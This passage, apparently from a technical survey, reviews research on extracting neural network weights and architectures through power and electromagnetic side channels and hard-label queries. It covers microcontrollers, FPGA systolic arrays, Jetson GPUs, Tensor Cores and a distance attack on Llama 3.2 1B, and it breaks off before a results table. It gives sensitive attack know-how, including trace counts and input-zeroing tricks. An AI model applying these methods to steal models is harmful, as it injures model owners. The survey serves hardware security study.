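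A copy with the same accuracy as the original is about as useful on similar data, but the two networks may still give different answers. The original convolutional network misclassified 2,153 of the 10,000 test images and the copy misclassified 2,189. If no image was in both groups, the networks would disagree on 4,342 images, or 43% of the test set. The MNIST networks could disagree on at most 369 of 10,000 images. The true numbers were probably much lower, but Batina and colleagues did not report them. Fidelity, the share of inputs on which two networks agree, matters to an attacker who wants to use the copy to predict the original's mistakes.

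Other researchers can't easily check how the attack handled every part of these networks. Joud and colleagues note that *CSI NN* doesn't mention recovering biases or explain in detail how to get from one weight to a complete network, and that the code isn't available. An attacker needs the biases to calculate the inputs to the next layer. The MNIST network would have 810 biases if every neuron had one.

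The signs of the weights are also hard to recover. After a ReLU, all inputs to the next layer are zero or positive, so a weight and its negative give products that differ only in the sign bit. Their predicted Hamming weights therefore always differ by one, and a constant difference does not affect correlation. Joud and colleagues instead looked at the partial sum, which moves further from zero when two successive products have the same sign and can move back towards it when they have opposite signs. This shows which weights share a sign, and the output of the ReLU shows which sign it is.

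In a simulation with little noise, 78.8% of neurons with two to eight weights had every sign recovered correctly. At that rate, a layer of 200 neurons would include about 42 with at least one wrong sign.

### Does the work grow in proportion to the network?

Batina and colleagues say that their attack scales linearly with the size of the network and that larger networks caused no additional difficulties. They give this maximum for the number of correlations to calculate:

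2 × N × n × 2ᵈ

N is the number of layers, including the input layer; n is the size of the largest layer; and d is the number of bits in a candidate weight. The 2 at the start is for the layer test.

The MNIST network has 784 inputs, four hidden layers of 200 neurons and 10 outputs, so N is 6 and n is 784. The formula gives 9,408 × 2ᵈ. But the number of weights is

784 × 200 + 3 × 200 × 200 + 200 × 10 = 278,800

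Testing every d-bit candidate once for each weight takes 278,800 × 2ᵈ correlations, about 30 times the stated maximum. With the 16-bit candidates that Batina and colleagues suggest as a simplification, that is about 18 billion correlations instead of 0.6 billion.

The formula gives too low a number because it counts the inputs to a layer but not the neurons that receive them. It could still be right if one correlation analysis covers a whole layer. Every neuron multiplies the same input at a different moment, so an attacker who compares the predictions with the full trace should see a peak for each neuron's weight. This doesn't reduce the amount of computing, because the trace of 200 neurons is about 200 times as long as the trace of one.

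The work is therefore proportional to the number of weights, which can grow much faster than the number of neurons. Doubling the MNIST network's hidden layers to 400 neurons each would roughly double the number of neurons but nearly triple the number of weights, to 797,600. The claim of linear scaling also depends on weights in deep layers taking no more traces to recover than those in the first layer, but simulations by Qaiss and colleagues contradict this.

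### Recovering weights from queries

Cryptographers have developed a different way to recover a network, using only its inputs and outputs. It relies on the sharp corner in the ReLU function. As an attacker gradually changes the input to a ReLU network, the output changes linearly until some neuron's sum crosses zero. The neuron then switches on or off, and the slope changes. An input that makes a neuron's sum exactly zero is called a critical point.

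Each critical point gives an equation for the neuron's weights and bias. Suppose a neuron calculates ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 3), and the attacker has found critical points at (2, 1) and (3, 3). The attacker sets the first weight to 1 and calls the second weight r and the bias s:

2 + r + s = 0

3 + 3r + s = 0

The solution is r = −0.5 and s = −1.5. The recovered values 1, −0.5 and −1.5 are half the true ones, which is harmless in a ReLU network. The attacker still has to find out which side of the critical points the neuron is active on, because −1, 0.5 and 1.5 would satisfy the same equations.

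By 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov could recover a network with one hidden layer and 100,000 parameters (weights and biases) from about 3 million queries, with a largest error of about 0.00000003, according to Joud and colleagues. The attacker needed the network's exact numerical output to see where the slope changed, but many products reveal only the winning class, called a hard label.

Chen, Dong and colleagues were the first to recover a working equivalent of a ReLU network from hard labels alone (*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, 2024). Their largest network had 1,024 inputs but only two hidden layers of two neurons each. Carlini and colleagues later recovered the hidden layers of a network with 935,370 parameters, but they assumed at each layer that the attacker had recovered the previous one perfectly.

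These attacks have trouble with networks that aren't fully connected. Max pooling discards most values, so a neuron can switch on or off without affecting the output. Some neurons also almost never switch, which makes their critical points hard to find.

### Using a probe to find critical points

Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024, final version 2026) solved both problems in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* by adding an electromagnetic probe. The attacker measures the signal of each ReLU to see whether the neuron is active, and uses equations to calculate the weights. The attacker has to know the architecture but doesn't need an identical device to practise on.

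First, the attacker records the signals from many ReLUs on random inputs and uses a standard algorithm to sort them into two groups. One group contains the active neurons and the other the inactive ones, but the attacker doesn't yet know which is which. The attacker then finds two inputs that put a neuron in different groups and repeatedly halves the distance between them by testing the midpoint, which leads to a critical point after about 40 readings. A neuron with n weights and a bias requires up to n + 1 critical points.

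To find the active side, the attacker compares the groups across all the neurons in a layer. This leaves only two possibilities for the whole layer, instead of the 2²⁵⁶ that would remain for a layer of 256 neurons if each were treated separately. The attacker calculates the layer's outputs for both possibilities and keeps the one whose outputs best fit the next layer's equations. The attack then continues layer by layer, as in *CSI NN*.

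Pooling layers no longer cause a problem because the attacker observes each neuron directly and can calculate the pooling. The attacker sets the output of any neuron that is always off to zero. If a neuron is always on, its ReLU has no effect, and the attacker can recover its weights together with those of the next layer.

Coqueret and colleagues tested the readings on a Cortex-M7 running X-Cube-AI, the chip maker's software for neural networks. Its ReLU always takes the same time, a precaution that Maji and colleagues had recommended. It copies the sign bit of the neuron's sum 32 times to create a mask that either keeps the sum or sets it to zero. The mask therefore consists of 32 ones or 32 zeros, the largest possible difference in Hamming weight. A single trace gave the correct state of a neuron 85.9% of the time. Majority voting raised this to over 99% with 7 traces and over 99.9% with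 13.

They then recovered four networks using only the winning class and simulated readings that were always correct:

| Network | Number format | Parameters | Queries | Fidelity | Largest error in a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024-2-2-1 | 64-bit | 2,059 | 142,000 | 99.5% | 0.00000000000016 |
| 3072-256-256-256-64-10 | 64-bit | 935,370 | 77 million | 97.2% | 0.00000001 |
| 3072-512-256-64-10 | 32-bit | 1,721,802 | 67 million | 93.2% | 4.9 |
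| Shortened MobileNetV1 | 32-bit | 5,234 | 397,000 | 88.4% | 0.05 |

Chen and colleagues had recovered the first network with 100% fidelity, but with about 41 times as many queries. Carlini and colleagues had attacked the second. MobileNetV1 is a convolutional network for small devices, and its shortened version includes a pooling layer. The largest network took about 39 queries per parameter, close to the 40 readings needed for one critical point. The number of queries therefore grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

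Most of the disagreement came from the last layer, which has no ReLU and therefore no critical points from which to recover it. Coqueret and colleagues instead trained a new last layer to imitate the original network's outputs. When they combined the recovered hidden layers of MobileNetV1 with the true last layer, fidelity rose from 88.4% to 99.56%.

Errors also grew from layer to layer. In MobileNetV1, the largest weight error was about 0.000002 in the first layer and 0.05 in the last hidden layer. In the network with 935,370 parameters, the largest error in the fourth layer was about 0.00000001, but it fell to less than a ten-thousandth of that when the researchers supplied the exact values of the earlier layers.

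An imperfect copy can still be very useful to an attacker. Coqueret and colleagues used their copies of the three larger networks to design small changes to images that would cause wrong answers. Depending on the network and method, 89.6% to 98.7% of these changes also caused wrong answers in the original networks. Training a copy of MobileNetV1 on the same queries and answers alone gave a fidelity of only 21.1%.

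The assumption of perfect readings matters because one wrong reading can ruin a critical point. With 40 readings that are each 85.9% reliable, only 0.2% of critical points would be correct. Using 13 traces per reading raises this to 96.1%, but the largest network would then require about 870 million traces, and about 120 of the 3,073 equations for each neuron in its first layer would still be wrong. Coqueret and colleagues suggest collecting extra critical points and discarding those that don't fit the rest, but haven't tested this.

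## Attacks on FPGAs, GPUs and AI accelerators

The networks that Batina and colleagues rebuilt ran on a microcontroller, which does one multiplication at a time. Larger networks usually run on hardware that does many at once. A graphics processor (GPU) has hundreds or thousands of small cores, and an AI accelerator has an array of multipliers designed for matrix multiplication. Researchers often build small accelerators on FPGAs to test attacks. The multipliers on a chip share a power supply, so a power trace records their combined signal. To use it, an attacker has to know which partial sums the chip calculates at the same moment.

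### How parallel signals mix

In the first worked example, a chip multiplied the inputs 1, 3, 5 and 7 by a secret weight of 3. Suppose a second multiplier multiplies the same inputs by 5 at the same time:

| Input | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming weight of 3 × input | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Hamming weight of 5 × input | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Combined signal | 4 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

The attacker can measure only the last row. The correlation for candidate 3 falls from 1.00 to 0.76, while the correlation for the wrong candidates 1, 2 and 4 rises from 0.43 to 0.65. Candidate 5, the weight in the second multiplier, also has a correlation of 0.65, so the attacker can't distinguish it from the wrong candidates.

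If the other multipliers worked on unrelated inputs, their signals would behave like random noise. The correlation between one signal and the total of n equally strong, independent signals is 1/√n, which is 0.25 for 16 multipliers. An attacker can overcome this noise by recording more traces. But many accelerators send the same input to a row of multipliers, each holding a different neuron's weight. Their signals then rise and fall partly together, and averaging doesn't separate them.

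*Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, published in January 2026, examines this case. The researchers first simulated multipliers with 8-bit weights and no measurement noise. For the eighth multiplication in each neuron, they fitted this formula to the correlation of the correct candidate, with n as the number of multipliers:

ρ = 0.482 × e^(−0.507n) + 0.393

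The formula gives a correlation of 0.57 for two multipliers, 0.46 for four and 0.40 for eight, and the correlation hardly changes with more than eight. The formula fits poorly for a single multiplier, giving 0.68 when the simulated correlation was exactly 1.

The correlation levels off because all the signals depend on the same input. Wrong candidates also correlate with those signals, so the leveling off doesn't help the attacker. In the simulation, wrong candidates overtook the correct one at about 10 multipliers for the first multiplication and about 15 for later ones. More traces would not have helped, because the simulation had no noise to average out.

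On a real FPGA, the attack failed with about eight multipliers, even with 100,000 traces. It worked with one multiplier and about 20,000 traces, but the correct candidate's correlation was only slightly higher than that of the best wrong one (about 0.79 compared with 0.77). The researchers had to recover the first two weights together, testing 65,536 pairs, because the chip loaded the next input just as it stored the first product, and the loading produced a stronger signal.

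These limits apply to measurements of the whole chip's power, not to an electromagnetic probe held over one part of it. The researchers concluded that on their FPGA, such a probe would have to isolate four or fewer multipliers.

### Systolic arrays

A systolic array is a grid of cells, each with a multiplier, an adder and a few registers. At every clock cycle, each cell passes numbers to its neighbours, so the chip can reuse a number many times after reading it from memory once. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is built around one.

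To multiply three inputs by three weights and add the products, the array goes through these steps:

```
clock 1:  a1×b1
clock 2:  a1×b1 + a2×b2
clock 3:  a1×b1 + a2×b2 + a3×b3
```

In a wavefront array, one cell performs all three steps and keeps the total, while inputs and weights move through the grid. In a TPU-type array, the weights stay in place, and each of three neighbouring cells performs one step and passes the total to the next. In both designs, a register holds each partial sum, and an attacker who knows the design can work out when the register's value changes.

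In *Model Reverse-Engineering Attack against Systolic-Array-Based DNN Accelerator Using Correlation Power Analysis* (2021), Yoshida, Shiozaki and colleagues attacked a 3 × 3 version of each design on an FPGA. They recovered the 8-bit weights in order, using the Hamming distance between successive partial sums. As on a microcontroller, the first weight was the hardest to recover. For a weight of 22, the candidates 11, 44 and 88 give almost the same predictions.

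Their solution, called chain CPA, works like the attack by Li and colleagues described earlier. The attacker keeps several candidates for the first weight and chooses among them only after testing the later weights. With four starting candidates, recovering three weights takes 256 + 4 × 256 × 2 = 2,304 tests, compared with almost 17 million for testing every combination.

The grid uses each column of three weights in three calculations, which gives the attacker three chances to recover it. On the wavefront array, ordinary CPA with 20,000 traces succeeded in seven of the nine calculations, while chain CPA succeeded in all nine. In one of the failures, ordinary CPA recovered the weights as 11, 23 and 36 instead of 22, 46 and 73, because the error in the first weight roughly halved the estimates of the other two.

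On the TPU-type array, chain CPA with 50,000 traces succeeded in seven of nine attempts. Both failures were in the first column, whose weights were −92, −20 and −104. The attack recovered these weights correctly once but returned −23, −5 and −26 twice, so a majority vote would have given the wrong answer. This probably happened because all three weights are multiples of four, and dividing them by four leaves the number of changing bits almost the same. The other columns each contain 73 or −73, which is odd, so their weights can't all be divided this way.

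Yoshida and colleagues assumed that the attacker could choose the inputs and knew the systolic array's design and the network's architecture, including its biases. Encrypting the weights in memory would not have stopped the attack, because the accelerator has to decrypt them before use. The test was easier than an attack on a complete product because, as Méndez Real and Salvador point out, the researchers built only the array, without the rest of an accelerator.

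### When more traces don't help

Li and colleagues also built a 3 × 3 TPU-type array. Their first attacks recovered the right-hand column of weights with 20,000 traces but could not recover the other columns even with 460,000. Simulated traces without noise gave the same result, so a weak signal was not the cause.

Inputs enter this array on the left and move right, so the same input can affect partial sums in two neighbouring columns at once. In one such pair of cells, the numbers of changing bits had a correlation of 0.29. The right-hand column was probably easiest to attack because the inputs go no further.

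The researchers solved the problem with a second, identical device. After recovering the right-hand column, they loaded its weights into the second device, set all the other weights to zero and ran the same inputs. They then subtracted these traces from the target's traces, which removed most of the right-hand column's signal. This let them recover the middle column and, after another round of subtraction, the left-hand one. Recovering the middle column took the most traces from the target, 40,000. For each of those traces, they also needed two from the second device.

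Yoshida and colleagues had recovered most of the weights in a similar array without a second device, so the type of array doesn't fully determine how well it resists attack. Li and colleagues' method takes more work as the number of cells grows, and they did not test it on a larger grid, such as the one in Google's first TPU, which had 65,536 multipliers.

Gongye, Luo and colleagues (2024) later attacked a highly parallel commercial FPGA accelerator with an encrypted design. According to *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, they recovered weights from kernels in the first two layers, but only in a simplified case with one input and one output channel.

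### Recovering the architecture

On parallel hardware, a network's architecture is much easier to recover than its weights. The chip still processes most networks layer by layer, and a layer's type and size affect how long it takes and how much power it draws. An attacker can recognize these patterns without separating the individual multiplications.

In *AI Attacks AI*, Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay attacked NVDLA, an open-source accelerator design from Nvidia. They ran its smallest version on an FPGA under Linux, with other tasks in the background. This version can apply eight kernels to the same input at once, which makes weights hard to recover. They trained neural networks on power traces and running times, then used these networks to identify the layers of LeNet, a small image-recognition network. They recovered details such as layer types, kernel sizes and numbers of output neurons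 with more than 95% accuracy.

*CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) studied larger networks on Nvidia's Jetson Nano, a small computer with a GPU. The 15 well-known convolutional networks had between 2.5 million and 43.3 million parameters. Some were easy to tell apart by eye. The three DenseNets produced similar electromagnetic patterns but took different times to run. NASNetMobile took about as long as EfficientNetB4, but its signal often dropped almost to zero.

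The researchers then trained a classifier on traces from copies of each network with different random weights. It identified the correct network in 99% of 900 test traces from copies not used in training. An attacker needs only one trace of the target but has to know that the target is one of the 15 networks, which makes the task much easier than reconstructing an unknown architecture. The researchers also trained and tested the classifier on the same device, with its GPU slowed to 76 MHz, less than a tenth of its maximum speed.

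In *Can One Hear the Shape of a Neural Network?* (2022), Maia, Xiao and colleagues recovered network architectures, but not weights, from magnetic readings of desktop GPUs. *TPUXtract* (2025) describes an attack to recover the architecture of networks running on Google's Edge TPU, a small commercial accelerator for devices. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues have since developed a way to protect weights on the same chip (*No TPU Left Behind*, 2025).

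### Finding partial sums in GPU code

Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues were the first to recover weights from a GPU through a physical side channel, in *BarraCUDA* (2023, final version 2025). They measured the electromagnetic signals of two small Nvidia computers, the Jetson Nano and the newer Jetson Orin Nano, and assumed that the attacker already knew the network's architecture.

The networks ran on TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running trained networks quickly. Its source code is not public, so the researchers studied the machine code to find the order in which it added the products. The order matters because an attacker who predicts a partial sum that the chip never calculates will find no correlation.

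With 16-bit floating-point weights, one instruction performs two multiplications but adds the products to two separate totals. Each total changes by one product at a time, so the attacker can recover one weight at a time. The researchers assumed that every weight lay between −5 and 5, which left 35,330 candidates for each.

With 8-bit weights, one instruction adds four products to the same total:

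new total = old total + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

The register never holds the total after only one of these products, so an attacker would have to guess all four weights together, which gives about 4.3 billion combinations. If three of the inputs are zero, only one product remains, and the attacker has 256 candidates to test.

The researchers also had to find when each weight affected the signal. They recorded one set of traces with a fixed weight and another in which that weight kept changing, while everything else stayed the same. Points where the two sets differed showed when the chip used the weight. This step requires an identical device on which the attacker can choose the weights. The GPU's timing varies slightly between runs, so they also had to align the traces.

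### What *BarraCUDA* recovered

The main target was EfficientNet-B0, one of the 15 networks in the architecture study. Horvath and colleagues report recovering 9,564 16-bit parameters from its first two convolutional layers on the Jetson Nano. They added biases to the first layer to test whether those could be recovered too. The number of traces needed varied widely between parameters, but 20 million were always enough. Recording them took 10 days.

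On the Orin Nano, the attack recovered 316 8-bit weights from the first layer. The input images had only one channel, so each partial sum depended on one new weight. The attack needed an average of 300,000 traces per weight and at most 3 million. Processing 16 images at once created 14 times as many threads but raised the requirement only to about 500,000 traces. The GPU can run only a limited number of threads at a time, so most of the extra work made the traces longer.

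They also attacked a separate fully connected layer with 784 inputs and 512 neurons, setting three of every four inputs to zero. The attack again took about 300,000 traces per weight. Every neuron in the layer receives the same inputs, so an attacker can use the same traces for all of them.

The 9,564 parameters are about 0.2% of EfficientNet-B0's 5.3 million. Once the traces were ready, recovering each 16-bit weight took about six minutes, so recovering the whole network would take about 60 years on one computer, though an attacker could divide the work among many. The researchers say they lacked the resources for a full extraction, but that a well-funded company or government would have them.

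The tests used random weights, not trained ones. They show that the GPU leaks weights, but the researchers did not rebuild a working network or measure a copy's accuracy. For 16-bit weights, they expected deeper layers to need no more traces than the first layers. Simulations by Qaiss and colleagues, calibrated to the noise in *BarraCUDA*, contradict this.

For 8-bit weights, *BarraCUDA* suggests that deeper layers would probably need more traces, because each partial sum there depends on four unknown weights. The attacker can't set the inputs of these layers directly, but could look for network inputs that produce the necessary zeros. Alternatively, the attacker could record many more traces and keep those in which ReLU happens to produce the zeros. The paper does not test either approach on a deeper layer.

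### Tensor Cores

*BarraCUDA* attacked the GPU's general-purpose cores, but large networks usually run on Tensor Cores, units that multiply small matrices with a single instruction. In *Kraken* (2026), Horvath and colleagues attacked the Tensor Cores of an Orin Nano with a probe close to the chip.

One instruction multiplied a 16 × 16 matrix of inputs by a 16 × 8 matrix of weights. In the accelerators that share one input among many multipliers, different weights produce competing signals. A Tensor Core also multiplies each weight by 16 different inputs at once, and an attacker can use this. All 16 results depend on the same weight, so the attacker can predict each of them and add the predictions:

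h(c) = HD₁(c) + HD₂(c) + … + HD₁₆(c)

HDᵢ(c) is the number of bits that would change in the i-th result if the weight were c. The sum of these counts matches the measured signal better than a prediction for a single result because the GPU stores the results at about the same time.

A convolutional layer also uses each weight at several moments as the kernel moves across the image. The researchers added the readings from two or three of these moments, squared the total and compared it with the sum of the predictions. They call this a higher-order attack, a term cryptographers use for attacks that combine several readings to defeat a defence called masking. Here, the researchers combined readings to try to reduce the number of traces needed.

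The target network had two convolutional layers, and the researchers recovered all 288 weights of the first. They recovered one 8-bit weight at a time, using chosen inputs with three of every four set to zero. For the attack without combined moments, the paper gives two different averages, 300,000 and 100,000 traces. In one example with three combined moments, the correct weight ranked first after just over 10,000 traces.

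*Kraken* contrasts these numbers with the "millions of traces" in *BarraCUDA*. But the largest numbers in *BarraCUDA* were for 16-bit weights on the older Jetson Nano. *BarraCUDA*'s average for 8-bit weights on the Orin Nano was also 300,000 traces, so the improvement depends on which of *Kraken*'s two averages is correct. Either way, the comparison is inexact because *Kraken* attacked different units at a higher clock speed.

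### Measuring a language model from a distance

The second half of *Kraken* concerns Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. The model ran on an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop GPU, while an antenna recorded the GPU's radio emissions from 25 cm away, or from 100 cm away through glass.

A language model produces text in short pieces called tokens, and each token requires one pass through the network. Horvath and colleagues could easily count the tokens in the recorded signal and see that the model took longer when it processed more texts at once. A statistical test with 300,000 traces showed that changing a single weight in the first layer affected the signal.

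Recovering a weight's value was much harder. Each result that the Tensor Core stored depended on eight weights. The researchers assumed that the attacker already knew the first seven, and tried to recover the eighth in the first layer's query, key and value matrices. Each weight had 5,106 candidate values. The researchers recorded 2 million traces at 100 cm, 500 for each of 4,000 different inputs, and averaged the traces for each input.

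| Matrix | Position of the correct weight among 5,106 candidates |
|---|---|
| Query | 1st |
| Key | 5th |
| Value | 12th |

Random guessing would put a correct weight in the top 12 only about 0.2% of the time, so the signal contained information about the weights. But the attack identified just one weight, and the researchers had to supply the seven before it.

An attacker who didn't know the other seven weights could hold their inputs constant, so that their combined contribution would be one unknown 32-bit number. The attacker would then have to test about 22 trillion combinations of that number and the eighth weight. Holding those inputs constant is difficult with a language model, because the model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers before the first multiplication. The attacker can choose the words but can't set those numbers individually.

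*Kraken* therefore does not show that an attacker can steal a language model's weights from a distance. The researchers describe the long-distance attack as a proof of concept that is not yet practical. They had suggested a smaller target, the weights added when a public model is adapted, but did not try to recover them. The close-range attack succeeded on a small image-recognition network, and its method of setting inputs to zero doesn't work on language models.

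### Results by type of hardware

| Hardware and study | Signal | What the researchers recovered | Traces from the target | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPGA with multipliers that share an input, *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* | Power | Two weights with one multiplier; none with about eight | 20,000 with one multiplier; 100,000 were not enough with eight | Inputs and hardware design |
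| FPGA, 3 × 3 wavefront array, Yoshida and colleagues | Power | All 9 weights | 20,000 | Network architecture and hardware design |
| FPGA, 3 × 3 TPU-type array, Yoshida and colleagues | Power | 6 of 9 weights, and two possible sets for the other 3 | 50,000 | Network architecture and hardware design |
| FPGA, 3 × 3 TPU-type array, Li and colleagues | Power | All 9 weights | 40,000 | Hardware design; identical device |
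| Jetson Nano GPU, Horváth and colleagues | Electromagnetic | Which of 15 known networks was running | 1 | List of the 15 networks; 15,000 practice traces |
| Jetson Nano GPU, Horvath and colleagues (*BarraCUDA*) | Electromagnetic | 9,564 16-bit parameters | Up to 20 million | Architecture; identical device |
| Jetson Orin Nano GPU, Horvath and colleagues (*BarraCUDA*) | Electromagnetic | 316 8-bit weights | 300,000 on average, up to 3 million | Architecture; identical device |
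| Jetson Orin Nano Tensor Cores, Horvath and colleagues (*Kraken*) | Electromagnetic, close to the chip | 288 8-bit weights | Average given as both 100,000 and 300,000 | Architecture and machine code; chosen inputs |
| RTX 4090 running Llama 3.2 1B, Horvath and colleagues (*Kraken*) | Electromagnetic, from 100 cm | 1 of 3 targeted weights | 2 million | Architecture and the seven preceding weights |

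## Why deep trained networks are hard to recover exactly

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues recovered weights from the first two layers of a network with random weights. A commercial product contains a trained network, and an attacker would want all its layers. Qaiss and colleagues studied that harder task in November 2026. Three of the eight researchers had worked on *BarraCUDA*, including Lejla Batina, the first author of *CSI NN*.

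In one study, even perfect measurements did not let an attacker recover every bit of a small trained network. A copy that worked as well as the original was much easier to obtain, but the number of traces needed rose steeply with the number of layers.

### An attack with perfect measurements

The researchers simulated the signal instead of measuring a chip. For each input image, they calculated every partial sum in the network and recorded its Hamming weight, or its Hamming distance from the previous sum. The simulated attacker therefore had noise-free bit counts and knew which weight each count belonged to. The attacker also knew the architecture.

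The attack was ordinary correlation power analysis, with the 16-bit floating-point numbers between about −5 and 5 as candidates. When several candidates tied, it chose the largest. Every later step relied on the weights already recovered, including any wrong ones. Many previous tests had avoided this problem by giving the attacker the correct earlier weights.

The main target was a published network that classifies 84.45% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. It has six convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and about 550,000 weights. It also uses batch normalization, which rescales the values passing between layers, but the attacker did not have to recover the parameters of that step.

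The attack on the network still got some weights wrong with 150,000 traces, while a similar noise-free attack on the AES cipher recovers the full key from fewer than ten. A network mostly multiplies and adds, so two similar weights lead to similar sums and are hard to tell apart. Similar keys are easier to distinguish because a cipher deliberately scrambles its data, which soon leads to very different predictions for each key.

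Errors varied from layer to layer rather than simply increasing with depth. The attack recovered the first layer completely with relatively few traces. As the number of traces grew, errors disappeared quickly in the third and fifth convolutional layers but slowly in the second and fourth. The last layer soon had no errors, while the layer before it improved slowly.

### Rounding makes different weights look identical

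A 16-bit floating-point number has only 10 fraction bits. Storable numbers are about 0.0005 apart between 0.5 and 1, but about 0.0078 apart between 8 and 16. Suppose an input is 1, and the attacker has to decide whether the weight is 0.75 or the next storable number, about 0.7505:

| Partial sum so far | After adding 0.75 | After adding 0.7505 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.8755 |
| 8 | 8.75 | 8.75 |

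In the second row, the chip can't store the exact sum, 8.7505, so it rounds it to 8.75. Seventeen neighbouring weights, from about 0.746 to 0.754, all produce 8.75. The chip holds the same bits for all of them, so an attacker couldn't tell them apart even with a perfect measurement of this sum. The attacker needs other inputs for which the sums differ.

Such inputs become rarer as the neuron adds more products, because the partial sum tends to grow. Qaiss and colleagues measured how often a weight and its neighbour gave identical sums. On average, this happened for about 25% of inputs for the first weight in a neuron and about 50% for the second, and the share approached 100% near the end of long sums. The longest sums in this network add 2,048 products.

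The 25% for the first weight comes from rounding in the multiplication. With an input of 1.25, neighbouring weights between 1 and 2 give products about 0.0012 apart before rounding. Weights close to 1 give products below 2, which are rounded to steps of about 0.001, so each weight has a different product. For weights close to 1.75, the products are above 2 and the steps are about 0.002, so some neighbouring weights give the same product.

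This helps explain why Fillo and colleagues could recover all 32 bits of a weight from so few traces. It was the first weight in its neuron, so there was no earlier sum to hide small differences.

### Why Hamming distance works better

Two candidates can give different sums that the attacker can't tell apart, because the attacker sees only each sum's Hamming weight, the number of 1s in its binary form. For example, two sums that are identical except that one ends in 01 and the other in 10 have the same Hamming weight.

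The Hamming distance also depends on the previous partial sum, which the attacker can calculate. If that sum ended in 01, the first candidate changes neither of the last two bits and the second changes both. If it ended in 10, the reverse is true. If it ended in 00 or 11, both candidates change the same number of bits, so the Hamming distance distinguishes them in only half the cases.

Some other endings favour the Hamming weight, but they are less common. If all the bits were random, two sums one step apart would have the same Hamming weight 25% of the time and the same Hamming distance about 15% of the time. In the simulation, Qaiss and colleagues needed 5,000 traces to restore the network's accuracy using the Hamming distance and 20,000 using the Hamming weight.

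But an attacker can't choose which of the two a chip leaks. On the Jetson Nano, Horvath and colleagues could use both, and in their examples the Hamming distance attack took longer to start favouring the correct weight, so the advantage in the simulation may be smaller on real hardware.

### Deeper layers receive less varied data

An image classifier reduces thousands of pixel values to one of a few classes. Its layers discard differences between images of the same class, and each ReLU turns negative values into zeros. The attacker needs values that vary between images, because an input that rarely changes reveals little about the weight that multiplies it.

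Suppose the first weight of a neuron is a whole number from 1 to 7, and its input is always 0 or 4. Every candidate predicts a Hamming weight of 0 when the input is 0 and a fixed higher number when it is 4. The predictions therefore rise and fall together, and all seven candidates have a correlation of 1.00. More traces don't help unless they contain a third input value.

This problem is extreme in networks with random weights. Qaiss and colleagues tested two such networks, using 10,000 traces for each. In the first, they drew weights uniformly at random between −5 and 5, and the values in the fourth convolutional layer became too large for a 16-bit number. In the second, they used the default starting weights from the machine-learning library PyTorch, and the values shrank towards zero. In both networks, the attack got every weight wrong from the fourth or fifth convolutional layer onward.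 It got much further in the trained network, so tests on random weights are a poor guide to how deep an attack can go.

The number of recovery errors also depends on the inputs. Earlier researchers, including Batina and colleagues, often used random inputs. In the trained network, random pixels caused more errors than real images in nearly every layer, especially the deeper ones. Images that the network classified badly also caused more errors from the fifth convolutional layer onward. The researchers suspect that suitable images keep the data in deep layers more varied. An attacker would therefore need many images like those the network was trained for, but wouldn't need labels.

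A convolutional layer gives the attacker another way to find varied data because it uses each weight at many positions in the image. One position may nearly always supply a zero while another supplies many different values. The researchers first used one fixed position for each kernel. They then calculated the inputs at every position from the layers they had already recovered and, for each weight, chose the position with the most distinct input values.

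On VGG-11, an 11-layer image-recognition network, 20,000 traces with chosen positions were enough to produce a working copy, while 40,000 traces with fixed positions were not.

Each weight in a fully connected layer multiplies only one input, so an attacker can't choose a different input to recover it. If that input is always zero, the attacker can't recover the weight, but the weight also doesn't affect the network's output. VGG-11 has many such weights in its second-to-last layer, and the copy worked without their correct values.

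### A weight and its negative can look the same

The simulated attack also ran into the sign problem that Joud and colleagues faced. When a layer's inputs come straight from a ReLU, the predictions for a weight and its negative differ only by a constant, which does not affect the correlation.

If the attacker chooses the wrong sign for a neuron's first weight, the best matches for the later weights also have the wrong signs, because together they produce the true partial sums with opposite signs. Hamming distance doesn't solve this problem, because the number of bits that differ between two successive sums stays the same when both change sign.

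Inputs of zero offer a small clue because they give the same prediction for either sign, which breaks the constant difference. But when Qaiss and colleagues added thousands of zeros to the data, the correlation between the two sets of predictions stayed above 0.998. An attacker with perfect measurements can use this small difference, but even a little noise would hide it.

The eight-layer network mostly avoids the problem because it applies batch normalization after each ReLU in its convolutional layers, which makes some values negative again. Only its last layer receives inputs that are never negative. Each of that layer's ten neurons calculates the score for one class, so reversing a neuron's signs makes the copy misclassify that class.

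This happened with 6,000 and 7,000 traces, and the copy's accuracy fell sharply, although 5,000 traces had been enough to restore it. The researchers corrected the error by testing a few labelled images from each class and reversing the signs for any class with consistently poor results.

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 normalize their values before the ReLU, so every layer after the first has this problem. The researchers solved it using the next layer. A kernel with the wrong signs gives the next layer wrong inputs, which lowers the correlations there, so the attacker can compare both versions and keep the one with the higher correlations.

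### Small errors fade, but large ones spread

Each step relies on earlier results, so a single wrong weight might ruin everything that follows. Joud and colleagues had warned that large errors could snowball in this way. In 2024, Horváth and colleagues also concluded from simulations that errors spreading between layers made existing methods inefficient, but they modeled the errors as random noise added to the weights.

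Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight in a kernel of 576 weights to the next storable number to see how a small error would affect the calculation. Within a few additions, more than 80% of the later partial sums were identical to the original ones. The same rounding that had made the weight hard to identify also removed most of the error's effect.

ReLU also removes an error when the correct sum and the wrong one are both negative, because it turns both into zero. Batch normalization reduced the share of wrong values too, but convolutional layers and max pooling increased it because each of their outputs depends on several inputs.

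This makes it hard to correct small errors later. In chain CPA, an attacker can use later weights to detect that the first was recovered as half or double its true value. But an error in only the last bit of a weight changes later sums so little that it is almost impossible to detect from them.

### A working copy needs far fewer traces

Since small errors do little harm, functional recovery is much easier than bit-exact recovery. The table shows the noise-free results with Hamming distance:

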